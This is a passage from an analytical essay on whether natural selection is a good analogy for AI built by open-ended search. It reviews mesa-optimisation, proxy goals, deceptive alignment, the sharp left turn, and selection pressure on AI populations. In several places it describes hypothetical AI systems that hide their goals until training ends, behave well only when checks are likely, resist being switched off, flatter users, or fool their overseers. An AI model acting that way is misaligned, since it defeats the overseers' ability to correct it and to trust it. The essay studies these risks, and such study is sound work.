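Not every inner learner is a mesa-optimiser, because a network could learn from experience by adjusting its behaviour without comparing plans against a goal. But recurrent networks can learn optimisation procedures, so Hubinger and colleagues thought a search could find a mesa-optimiser without anyone intending it.

Their main reason for expecting this is the variety of the world. Imagine that an outer search has a budget of $P$ bits, where each bit is enough to cut the remaining candidates in half. It faces $N$ kinds of situation, and each needs completely different behaviour. The search can spend $f(x)$ bits on making an agent that does $x$ bits of searching for itself. It spends the rest on ready-made habits, which it has to divide among all $N$ situations. The agent, by contrast, can direct its whole effort at the situation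 in front of it. The total for each situation is

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the model assumes that the search settles on the $x$ that makes this as large as possible. To see what this implies, take $P = 10{,}000$ and suppose, purely for illustration, that $f(x) = x^2$.

| Kinds of situation | Best $x$ | Bits per situation | Bits per situation from habits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
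| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Making an agent that does its own searching is barely worthwhile when there are 10 kinds of situation, but when there are 1,000, the best use of the whole budget is to make such an agent and rely on it in every situation.

If the model is roughly right, it matters a good deal for open-ended search, because that search keeps raising $N$. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make mesa-optimisers less likely by restricting each AI system to a narrow range of tasks, which is the opposite of what Clune proposes.

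A second pressure comes from compression. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more room than a short program that can find its way through any maze. A search that favours short descriptions may therefore find the general program even if it trains on only one maze. Biological evolution had this bottleneck, since DNA specifies the brain only indirectly. Ordinary deep learning does not, because training sets every weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues note that the bottleneck might return when a meta-learner has to find one procedure for designing networks that work on many problems. In this respect Clune's route is closer to evolution than ordinary training is.

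These are theoretical arguments, and Hubinger and colleagues describe the model as a toy with questionable assumptions. One is that building an agent that searches well takes the same effort however varied the world is. The search that produces the agent also has to reach it in small steps that mostly improve the score, and a partly formed planning procedure may be useless. That obstacle might be smaller for a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps agents that score worse than their parents.

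### Many goals fit the same record

Suppose that a search does produce a mesa-optimiser. Which goal will it have? Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as two nested searches. In the notation from earlier, where $S$ is the selection criterion, and with $G_\theta$ for the goal of an agent with internal settings $\theta$ and $\pi$ for a way of behaving,

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(\pi_\theta)\,], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_\theta(\pi)\,]$$

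The agent acts on its own goal, $G_\theta$, but the outer search selects agents by their behaviour and never compares $G_\theta$ with $S$ directly. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training environment, the search cannot select for the right one.

This can go wrong, for example, in a hypothetical search that breeds foraging agents and scores them by the energy in the food they choose. Four foods exist during the search.

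| Food | Sweetness | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1 | 20 |
| Roots | 3 | 80 |
| Figs | 6 | 150 |
| Honey | 9 | 300 |

One agent wants energy and another wants sweetness. Each trial offers two of four foods, and in all six possible pairs the sweeter food also has more energy, so both agents get a perfect score. Another million trials with the same foods would not distinguish them.

Suppose there is also a sweetener with a sweetness of 12 and no energy. Given all five foods, the agent that wants energy takes the honey and gets 300 units of energy, while the agent that wants sweetness takes the sweetener and gets none. The second agent is no less competent than it was, because it identifies the sweetest food as reliably as before.

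Greater ability can make an agent with the wrong goal do worse on the selection criterion, because the agent is better at getting what it wants. If the sweetener is rare and the agent finds it one day in ten, eating honey on the others, it averages 270. If the agent learns to manufacture the sweetener and so has it nine days in ten, its average falls to 30.

Training on more varied foods helps. Suppose the experimenters add nuts, which have a sweetness of 2 but provide 400 units of energy. The agent that wants sweetness now prefers honey to nuts and loses points. But an agent that likes sweetness and fat equally could still get a perfect score if nuts rate 9 for fattiness and the other foods rate 0. It would give nuts a total of 11 and correctly prefer them to honey, but it would still choose the sweetener, which totals 12. Each new food rules out some wrong goals, but the experimenters cannot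 easily tell how many are left.

Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. Afterwards it might look for doors or for red things. Researchers have since seen this kind of failure in simple video games. Another example from Hubinger and colleagues shows that even an informative environment may not be enough to determine what an agent cares about. An agent presses a button, a lamp comes on ten seconds later, and only then does the agent get its reward. From the delay, the agent can learn that the reward depends on the lamp. But selecting on behaviour cannot separate an agent that cares about the lamp from one that cares about pressing the button, because both will press as often as they can.

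### Why the search would settle on a proxy

So far the right goal is only one of many that fit, but Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why a search might actively favour the wrong ones. An agent that pursues a good proxy does not need to work out why the proxy matters. A child who dislikes pain will avoid stubbing a toe without further thought, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would first have to realise that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. The search has in effect done part of the agent's reasoning in advance, and the agent can use the saved effort to make better plans.

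Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion in *Thou Art Godshatter* by considering the order in which abilities evolved. Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could reason about the distant future. An animal eats sugar in autumn because it tastes good. It cannot work out that the sugar will become fat and help it survive the winter to mate in spring. When the ancestors of humans became able to plan, they used planning to satisfy the desires they already had. Adding planning to existing desires was a much smaller change than replacing them all with a single desire for fitness.

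Yudkowsky accepts that a mind devoted purely to fitness is possible, and that another billion years of selection might produce one. This leaves some room for optimism, since an outer search that keeps running after capable agents appear might eventually correct their goals. Early humans could not learn about genes from anything they saw or heard, so a concern for genetic fitness would have had to be inborn, whereas an AI system could read about the process that produced it.

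But an agent can know what the search rewards without caring about it. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that wants to reach corner B of a small grid, while the search rewards reaching corner A. The agent will have five runs, and the search can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, the search changes its goal to A, and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A on both of those runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B on the remaining three. An agent that understands this has a reason to behave perfectly until training ends, which the paper calls deceptive alignment.

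The argument requires the agent to care about what happens after the search next changes it, understand what the search is selecting for, and expect the selection to stop at some point. Hubinger and colleagues mostly consider training that gradually adjusts a single agent, so the argument does not automatically apply to a search that discards some agents and copies others. An open-ended search also has no planned end, although an agent might expect to escape from it.

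### Skill spreads further than goals

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that some AI system will fairly suddenly become capable in fields far from anything in its training, such as bioengineering. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and thinks the system's good behaviour will not carry over to the new fields even though its abilities will.

Soares's reason is that failure corrects an agent's bad reasoning, but nothing comparable corrects its goals. An agent with false beliefs about chemistry will fail when it acts on them, whatever its goal, so agents with very different goals end up learning the same chemistry. In the food example, both agents would benefit from understanding sugar molecules better, but no fact about the molecules would lead the one that wants sweetness to want energy. He adds that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched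 off, so restraints that worked in training may also weaken as the agent becomes more capable.

The asymmetry is plausible for an agent that people have stopped correcting. If they keep training it as it enters new fields, they can still reward good behaviour there. Soares acknowledges that people can foresee problems, which natural selection could not, but he does not think current proposals take enough advantage of this. Much then depends on how sudden the change is and whether an agent with the wrong goal would reveal that goal while people could still act.

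He told Clearer Thinking that the good behaviour of today's AI models is not evidence either way. Someone watching early humans might have held that they cared about reproduction, or that they cared about other things and would one day invent birth control. Both theories predicted that cleverer humans would have more children at the time. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{right goal} \mid \text{good behaviour})}{P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{good behaviour})} = \frac{P(\text{right goal})}{P(\text{proxy})} \times \frac{P(\text{good behaviour} \mid \text{right goal})}{P(\text{good behaviour} \mid \text{proxy})}$$

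and if both theories predict good behaviour equally well, the last fraction is 1 and nobody should change their mind. This works against complacency, but it gives no support to pessimism either. The pessimist needs evidence from cases where the theories make different predictions.

Soares thinks such cases exist. Chatbots have encouraged the delusions of people losing touch with reality, although the same chatbots, when asked, say the right advice is to get some sleep. He takes this as a sign that they have something like a drive to please. But developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, which flattery earns, so the chatbots could be pursuing exactly what they were rewarded for. The fault would then lie in the selection criterion. Soares agrees that the line between these two explanations is blurry.

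### From "not fitness maximisers" to a forecast about AI

Soares has also complained that people conflate two claims. The weaker one, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans do not maximise their inclusive genetic fitness. He asks readers to imagine an offer that hardly anyone would accept, in which their enjoyment of beautiful scenery is replaced with a calculation that would serve their reproduction better.

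The stronger claim is that if an AI cared about human values only in the way that humans care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. This needs a separate argument because people do care about something close to fitness, in that most parents love their children. Soares replies that parents would still love their children if the children swapped their genes for silicon, which would be a disaster for genetic fitness. Loving one's children promotes fitness in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones, which a very powerful AI could create.

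That reply shows only that a near match may not be good enough. The outcome also depends on whether the AI has rivals and how much weight it gives to the values it shares with people. Some people hope that an AI that has to deal with other intelligent agents would acquire fairness and honesty, as humans did, but Soares considers this wishful thinking.

Yudkowsky and Soares brought these ideas to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a parable from the book, retold in *IABIED Book Review*, two aliens try to predict what humans will want. One reasons that evolution selects for fitness, so humans will eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to produce children. The other correctly predicts that humans will have drives that used to correlate with fitness. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online companion to the book, calls human desires "proxies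 of proxies" because, for example, sweetness correlated with nutrition, and nutrition correlated with having children.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly criticize the ordinary training of large AI models by gradient descent, but they expect any method of growing a superintelligence to run into similar trouble. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they worry that an AI trained to win people's approval might one day find that drugging them works best. It might also want something that resembles human happiness as little as sucralose resembles sugar. They think it could harm people without hating them, just as people harm orangutans by destroying their forests for the land.

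Yudkowsky and Soares, like Ecoffet and colleagues, are glad that humans came to value love and beauty instead of reproduction alone. They draw a very different lesson from it, because AI developers would be in evolution's position, and the new minds would leave behind the things people value. They want everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence until this is no longer likely.

Proponents of this view say that an AI's goals are impossible to predict, yet they are sure that the outcome will be disastrous. *IABIED Book Review* compares their position to that of someone who cannot predict the winning lottery number but knows that their own ticket will almost certainly lose. The reasoning is that very few possible goals leave room for human beings, so an unpredictable goal will probably be a bad one. The human case fits this comparison rather poorly, because natural selection gave people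 desires for food, sex and children, which had long been closely connected with fitness, rather than random desires. An AI's goals would presumably have some connection with its selection criterion as well, so the case for near-certain disaster depends on the stronger claim that even a close connection would not be enough to prevent it.

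## The view that human evolution is a poor guide to AI

The forecast that Yudkowsky and Soares draw from human history works only if a search for AI would resemble natural selection in the ways that gave humans goals of their own. Many critics think it would not, and some add that evolution did not really fail with humans. Most of these critics are discussing ordinary training, in which developers adjust the weights of one large network. Open-ended meta-learning is more like evolution, so objections that work well for ordinary AI may work less well for it.

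### Genes and lifetimes

Evolution shapes a person's values indirectly, through genes that specify how the brain learns and which experiences feel rewarding. The values then form over years of experience. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this makes evolution a poor model of ordinary training, which directly adjusts the network that does the thinking. Pope finds learning within a single human lifetime more informative, because rewards and values seem more closely linked there. For example, someone who grows up happily with dogs rarely wants a world without them.

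Selection also needs variation to act on. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not vary in how much they cared about it.

Pope also rejects the usual reading of contraception and diet cola, which is that evolution trained humans in one environment and their behaviour changed when they entered another. Pope argues that modern people are new learners who grew up around supermarkets. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two networks trained on different data, so their behaviour should differ.

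Soares's "sharp left turn" relies on another piece of human history, the sudden growth of human abilities after millions of years of slow change. Pope gives this jump a specific cause. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only the slow change in genes carries over. Humans got around this by teaching one another. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Suppose that a generation makes $n$ updates and passes on a fraction $k$ of what it learns. Even if $k$ is only one in 10,000, culture gains about

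$$n \times k = 1.2 \text{ billion} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 120{,}000$$

updates for each step of evolution. If an update and an evolutionary step are worth roughly the same, culture moves about 100,000 times faster.

On this account, humans leapt ahead because they began to keep a huge amount of learning that had previously been lost. Ordinary AI development has no similar gain available, because developers already put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. To repeat the human jump, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose own training signal ignored human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised, just as evolution does not intervene when a young animal is learning the wrong thing. Pope compares this to a car maker using landmines as hubcaps.

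He still thinks that AI could improve very quickly, for example by taking over AI research or gathering its own training data. But he expects most alignment methods to survive such advances. He lists eight of these methods and eleven recent technical improvements, and does not expect any of the improvements to clash seriously with any of the methods. The main exception is methods that depend on a network's internal structure.

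The essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which prompted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz to answer it. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz (2023) argues that the conditions are much too strict. He thinks an inner learner could cause trouble whether or not anyone created it deliberately, and with far less than a billionfold advantage, as long as the outer process could not control it. AI systems that do AI research would also build on one another's work, much as people did through culture. Nor would he be reassured if values depended on the details of each learner's training, because developers keep changing those details.

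Mowshowitz also argues that if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop and people had remained devoted to their genetic fitness, everyone would have counted that as good news about AI. He concludes that what did happen should count at least a little as bad news.

Pope replied that his conditions were only for a jump with the same cause as the human one. He also denied that the human case is evidence of any general tendency. Evidence favours a theory only if it would be less likely without it, and he thinks

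$$P(\text{human jump} \mid \text{general tendency}) \approx P(\text{human jump} \mid \text{no general tendency}) \approx 1$$

because evolution's two levels were enough to produce the jump by themselves. He says something similar about values. Take the harmless assumption that agents simply do what they learned to do. In ordinary training it predicts nothing alarming. Add a second level, and a new generation that learns from different data, and it predicts that modern humans will behave very differently from their ancestors.

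Mowshowitz agreed that if the outcome was that certain, people should discuss the mechanism instead of citing evolution. This seems right, and it supports Pope's argument about ordinary training a good deal. But it also means that anyone who builds AI with the same two-level mechanism should expect similar results.

### Moving targets and lasting drives

Another objection is that fitness was never the target of natural selection. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that the favoured traits keep changing. For example, England's peppered moths were mostly light until soot blackened some cities. Birds there could then spot light moths more easily, and dark moths became the majority. Light moths became common again when the air got cleaner.

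We can calculate fitness after selection has happened. A breeder who likes light moths might start with 100 moths and let all 36 light ones breed, along with 36 of the 48 in-between ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. If each moth that breeds contributes 100 copies of its colour gene to the next generation, the light version of the gene leaves 45 copies for every one it started with, and the dark version leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the two versions' fitness, but the breeder only wanted light moths. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the related objection that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but accepts that the argument could be restated with evolution as a loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

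If selection favours particular traits, it matters whether people still have the drives it gave them. Sotala thinks they mostly do. A neglected baby soon dies, so people evolved to want children and look after them, as well as to want sex. They have always weighed the desire for children against other things. Among the Ache, who lived by foraging in Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children, and fieldworkers among the Ayoreo of Bolivia counted 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers have to carry small children from place to place, while farmers can put children to work and have more of them. Modern contraception may therefore have brought people closer to how their foraging ancestors lived. In one 2022 survey, 78% of people either had children or wanted them.

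Human drives survived an enormous growth in human abilities, even though selection had pulled our ancestors in many directions. Sotala takes this as weak evidence for optimism. Developers could train an AI for a single, unchanging purpose, which it might keep even more reliably.

A commenter under the post accepted most of these facts but not the conclusion. The commenter argued that the danger is that the same drives have different effects in new conditions, so the drives themselves need not change. For example, an AI might make people happy only because unhappy people would switch it off. If people lose the power to do so, the AI will act differently even though its drives are the same. The commenter added that changing targets are common in AI as well. AlphaGo learned by playing against versions of itself, so a tactic that won early games stopped winning once its opponents had learned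 to counter it.

Sotala replied that winning remained the goal in Go throughout, whereas selection can reverse itself completely. For example, some bacteria make a toxin along with an antidote. This helps them while their rivals have no antidote, but once only immune bacteria are left, the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. Sotala accepts the weaker version of the argument from evolution, that trained behaviour may stop serving its original purpose when conditions change. He thinks the human record counts against the stronger version, that the behaviour will drift so far that nobody could recognise the original purpose in it.

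The commenter thought the weaker version was worrying enough. We use reasoning to decide how to act on broad drives such as curiosity and concern for others, so these drives can suddenly lead to something new, like the eradication of smallpox. Sotala answered that ancient people would have understood why anyone would want to end a disease.

He has the stronger argument about humans, who have not turned into something alien to their ancestors. But his argument shows that drives last, which is good only if they were the right drives to begin with. The AI in the commenter's example has a very stable drive, but not the right one.

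### Eight billion humans

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured by the number of copies of their genes. Few people think about genetic fitness, but he considers this unimportant because he thinks only the outcome matters. If AI served human goals as well as humans have served their genes, the result would be better than almost anyone hopes for.

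He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, perhaps built by intelligent dinosaurs, but nobody has found any. A commenter pointed out that intelligence may be rare, in which case the lack of ruins is only weak evidence.

The main reply is that selection favors genes that increase their share of the population, not their total number of copies. A gene's share can rise while its number of copies falls. Suppose a selfish gene is carried by a fraction $p$ of a population. An individual without the gene leaves $1.2 - 0.4p$ offspring on average, and a carrier leaves 0.1 more.

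| Share of carriers | Offspring of a non-carrier | Offspring of a carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Half | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Almost all | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A gene can spread because its carriers always do better than their neighbours, yet shrink the population by a tenth in each generation once nearly everyone has it. Judged by relative share, humans look less successful, because many people knowingly pass up chances to increase their own genes' share. Cannell considers this a quibble and says humans do well by any reasonable measure.

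Another commenter granted that humanity has so far stayed well clear of catastrophic failure, but thought it too early to judge. People might one day upload their minds to computers and leave no DNA behind. Whether that would be a failure depends on what evolution was "for". Its history is equally consistent with a search for copies of DNA and a search for copies of the same information in any form, because the two searches would so far have produced the same results.

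Cannell measures success by the whole species, so the result would be the same even if many individuals had disastrous goals. This strengthens his argument if the future contains many AI systems that keep one another in check. He later accepted that the comparison fails if a single AI suddenly takes over the world. That would be more like one medieval person gaining magical powers, and we would have to hope that the person was good.

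### Doubts that anyone will build AI like this

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, thinks the debate may be about the wrong kind of machine. He defines the evolution-like route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by three features: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one; the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people who look at the result have no idea why it learns; and the inner algorithm is intelligent without the outer one still running. He expects AGI to have at most two of these features.

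He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that programmers write, and a human lifetime to the AI's training. In this comparison, programmers take the place of evolution, just as the Wright brothers studied birds but designed their aeroplanes themselves.

Byrnes also gives a more technical reason. Automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may run for weeks on expensive hardware but rest on a few fairly simple principles. If each candidate algorithm has to learn about the world from scratch before anyone can score it, a single test could take months.

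Picking the best of 1,000 candidates gives about 10 bits of information. If each round takes a month, ten years of searching gives about 1,200 bits. That is enough to set a few dozen parameters precisely, but a large neural network has billions. Byrnes expects programmers to lose patience long before the ten years are up, look at what went wrong and fix it themselves.

He also thinks a learning algorithm found inside a neural network would run slowly. For example, a network that needs to sort a list has to build a sorting routine out of matrix multiplications, which is far slower than the ordinary routine a programmer would use. He expects a slowdown of several orders of magnitude, though a commenter thought it would be well under tenfold.

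Another commenter accused Byrnes of ignoring existing research, including Clune's, and pointed to a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a system learns from the gap between one prediction and the next. Byrnes replied that people had written nearly all of the program, and that the search had supplied one formula, containing at most 104 bits of information by his count, from a set the researchers had built to include the known method.

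This was a good answer in 2021, but language models have since made it weaker. When the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites an agent, the changes come from a model that has already learned a lot about programming, so the search doesn't have to find every part of the design by trial and error. Recursive's Eureka Machine likewise helped design most parts of a working language model. However, these systems mostly produce readable code and variations on familiar parts, which is closer to what Byrnes expected than to a learning algorithm that nobody recognises.

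He also wrote that he expected very difficult problems with the AI's goals whether or not it was designed by hand, and that he had no idea which route would make safety easier.

### What is left when an outer search does build the AI

Most of the critics were not writing about nested searches, and their objections fare quite differently when we apply them to a nested search. The table includes two points from Pope and Byrnes, about supervision and design, that apply to any AI people build on purpose.

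| Reason to doubt the comparison with evolution | Ordinary training | Outer search over inner learners |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution worked on two separate levels | Strong | Weak, since the search has two levels as well |
| Evolution's target kept changing | Fairly strong | Strong if people fix the criterion, weak if competition or survival sets it |
| Humans have multiplied enormously | Moderate | Weak, since success for the agents may not be success for people |
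| People can test and correct AI as it learns | Strong | Fairly strong, if they check learners during their runs |
| People design the AI deliberately | Strong | Depends on how much they leave to the search |

Open-ended meta-learning weakens the two-level objection the most. In the notation from earlier, the outer search sets the learning rule $\varphi$, and the agent's goals form in $\theta$ as it learns. A learner placed in an unfamiliar world starts a new life with new experiences, which is how Pope describes modern humans. He says that if inner learners take billions of steps and then disappear before the outer search takes its next one, the process "would necessarily experience a sharp left turn" once the learners could build on their predecessors' progress.

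Existing searches are far from that extreme. Pope notes that Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a well-known method for finding starting weights that let a model learn quickly, used only 10 to 40 times as much computing in its inner loop as in its outer one. With that ratio as $n$ in the formula for culture, even perfect inheritance ($k = 1$) would make progress about 40 times faster, compared with 100,000 times for humans. Later researchers got similar results after removing almost all of the inner loop.

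Many searches also pass learning on from the start. POET copies trained walkers from course to course, and an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine inherits its parent's code. Such searches have less lost learning to recover, so a sudden jump like the one in human evolution is less likely. A riskier design would use long-lived learners that all start from nothing and later find a way to pass on some of what they learn. Byrnes thinks this design would be too slow for anyone to use. That is some protection for now, but it would weaken if computing became much cheaper or if learners needed less time to show their abilities.

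An outer search can also shape its learners more directly than genes shape a brain. According to Byrnes, the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion connections, so people have to learn almost everything they know. But in the recurrent networks that Clune describes, the search sets every weight. When agents are built around a frozen language model, most of their values presumably come from that model's ordinary training. Pope's objection still largely applies to those agents, even though an outer search rewrites the code around the model.

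The strength of Sotala's objection depends on who sets the selection criterion. The Darwin Gödel Machine scores every agent on the same kind of coding problems, so its target is very steady. POET is more like AlphaGo. Its scoring rule never changes, but a crouching walk gains points on one course and loses them on another. If a search let agents compete to survive, the traits it favoured might change as often as they did for the moths. A steady criterion can still reward the wrong behaviour, and if selected drives last as well as Sotala believes, the resulting agents will keep pursuing the wrong thing.

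The size of the human population is even less reassuring for AI produced by open-ended search. In Cannell's comparison, people take the place of evolution, and success means that their own goals are advanced. But an open-ended search may reward survival or copying, which are not what its creators want. Agents that had copied themselves onto every computer in the world would be very successful by that criterion.

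Testing is the advantage that carries over best. Evolution only scored whole lives, by whether they led to descendants. Experimenters can stop a learner halfway, examine it, and make the search care about what they find. If $v_t$ is 1 when a check at step $t$ catches unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise, the search can reward

$$S(\theta_T, w) - \lambda \sum_t v_t$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily each violation counts. This selects against bad behaviour that appears while the agent is still learning, including behaviour that would not have affected its final score. But it only penalises what the checks detect, and an agent that recognised the checks could behave well whenever one was likely. Mowshowitz doubts that an outer process could keep hold of an inner one that had become much better at the relevant tasks, and he warns that tests on today's systems may not apply to much more capable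 ones.

The last difference from evolution, deliberate design, holds to the extent that people still make the design choices. In most current searches, people choose the building blocks and the tests, and often the learning rule too, so they have some idea in advance of what they will get. Clune's programme aims to leave most of these choices to the search. The more it succeeds, the smaller this difference will be.

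## The view that selection run by people is breeding, not natural selection

Pope, Soares and the others disagree about whether AI development resembles evolution closely enough for human history to be a guide. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the stronger claim that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development is more like dog breeding, because people choose which systems to keep. In 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher argued for an intermediate position in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

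### Three conditions for natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed. The members of a population must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can also apply to languages, web browsers or AI agents. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three because companies and armies will want different agents for different jobs, developers will reuse designs and data from earlier systems, and people will copy the agents that work best.

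The Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary theory, gives the result. If copies exactly resemble their originals, it reduces to

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c, z)}{\bar c}$$

where $z$ is some trait, $c$ is the number of copies that an agent leaves, and a bar marks an average. A trait becomes more common if agents that have it leave more copies. Suppose that half of all agents are easy to switch off and half are so tightly woven into a company's work that removing them is a nuisance. If the easy ones leave 1 copy each on average and the awkward ones 1.5, the awkward ones grow from 50% of the population to 60% in one generation.

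Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they spread an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends to. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions. Hendrycks expects something similar in business. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will often make more money, and other companies will copy it.

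Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about the goals of one very powerful system, whereas Hendrycks worries about a whole population of AIs. Even if some developers build AI that treats people well, others may build less scrupulous AI that spreads faster. Competition also discourages oversight, because a company that checks every decision its agents make will be slower than one that doesn't.

His historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand as it has improved. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using rules people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess, and large language models picked up abilities their developers had not anticipated. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems are selfish.

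Hendrycks anticipates the objection that people are doing the selecting. He replies that competition largely determines what they select, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". People may also become too dependent on some agents to remove them, just as nobody could now shut down the internet and start again with a more secure design.

### Who controls reproduction

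Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Suppose that buyers in the example above avoid agents that are awkward to remove, so that each of these agents leaves only 0.5 copies. Their share then falls from 50% to 33%. Lewontin's definition counts both this case and the original example as natural selection, and the same equation describes both, but the trait declines here and spreads in the original. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that AI will evolve, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors.

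They prefer a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with dimensions that include how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how smoothly fitness changes as traits change. A population can be a textbook case of natural selection or a marginal one, depending on its position in this space. AI development is some way from the textbook case. Companies borrow one another's ideas, so lines of descent mix, and engineers can redesign a system in one large step. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide what to change and especially what to keep.

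Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed by themselves have gone feral. Many dogs are gentle because people killed the aggressive ones or did not breed from them, but some breeders wanted fierce dogs and got them. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could breed extremely lethal AI while keeping full control of its reproduction.

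Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition must make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards, and a careless airline can go out of business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. They concede that AI has many more uses than an aircraft, and so more ways to fail, and that its workings are much harder to understand. But they note that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

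The airline example shows that competition can reward safety when buyers can tell which products are safe. A plane crash is hard to miss, and the customers are among the victims. The example is less reassuring for AI that has hidden faults or harms people other than its buyers. Breeders can also choose a poor selection criterion, as users would if they kept whichever chatbot flattered them most. Boudry and Friederich make a good case that breeding need not produce a drive for dominance, but it could still produce many other unwanted traits.

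One possible exception is an agent that understands what people are selecting for and hides its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent would have to be selfish already, so its deception cannot explain how it became selfish. They are right about that, but an agent could also acquire bad goals without natural selection. It could learn a proxy goal during training, as Hubinger and colleagues describe, and then hide it. Boudry and Friederich do not rule this out, but they set it aside because it would not be a Darwinian process.

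### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), but they are more worried. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control copying. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and people's control erodes.

Müller and colleagues give Tierra as one example of an ecosystem. It is a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such worlds produce parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception without anyone asking for them. These programs are far too simple to plan anything. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research,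 adds the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. Müller and colleagues conclude that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it was as intelligent as people.

AI could also evolve faster than living things because it can pass on what it has learned. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports another suggestion, that a language model could identify what it needs to survive, then find code that meets that need and add it to itself. Bacteria do something similar when they take up resistance genes from other species.

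Müller and colleagues do not think breeding is safe either. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which make no difference to how easily people can control them. But AI developers select for intelligence, and people stay in control of animals largely because they are more intelligent than the animals.

The Price equation shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose 40 of 100 agents do well on a benchmark and leave 2 copies each, while the other 60 leave 0.5 copies on average. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 can fool their overseers. If these 20 make up a fifth of each group, they will still be a fifth of the next generation. But if 14 of them are among the high scorers and 6 among the rest, they will leave 31 of the 110 copies, and their share will rise to 28%. Although nobody selected for the ability to fool overseers, it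 spread because it was correlated with high scores.

Boudry replies that greater ability does not bring a desire to escape. Chess programs have become far better than any human player, and they are as easy to control as ever. This is a fair warning against equating intelligence with ambition, but chess suits his argument because a chess program, however well it plays, cannot understand its operators or change the computer it runs on. A coding agent can at least change its computer. The *ability* to evade control seems very likely to grow as agents become more capable. It is much less clear whether the *inclination* will grow too, and chess programs and cows provide little evidence about that.

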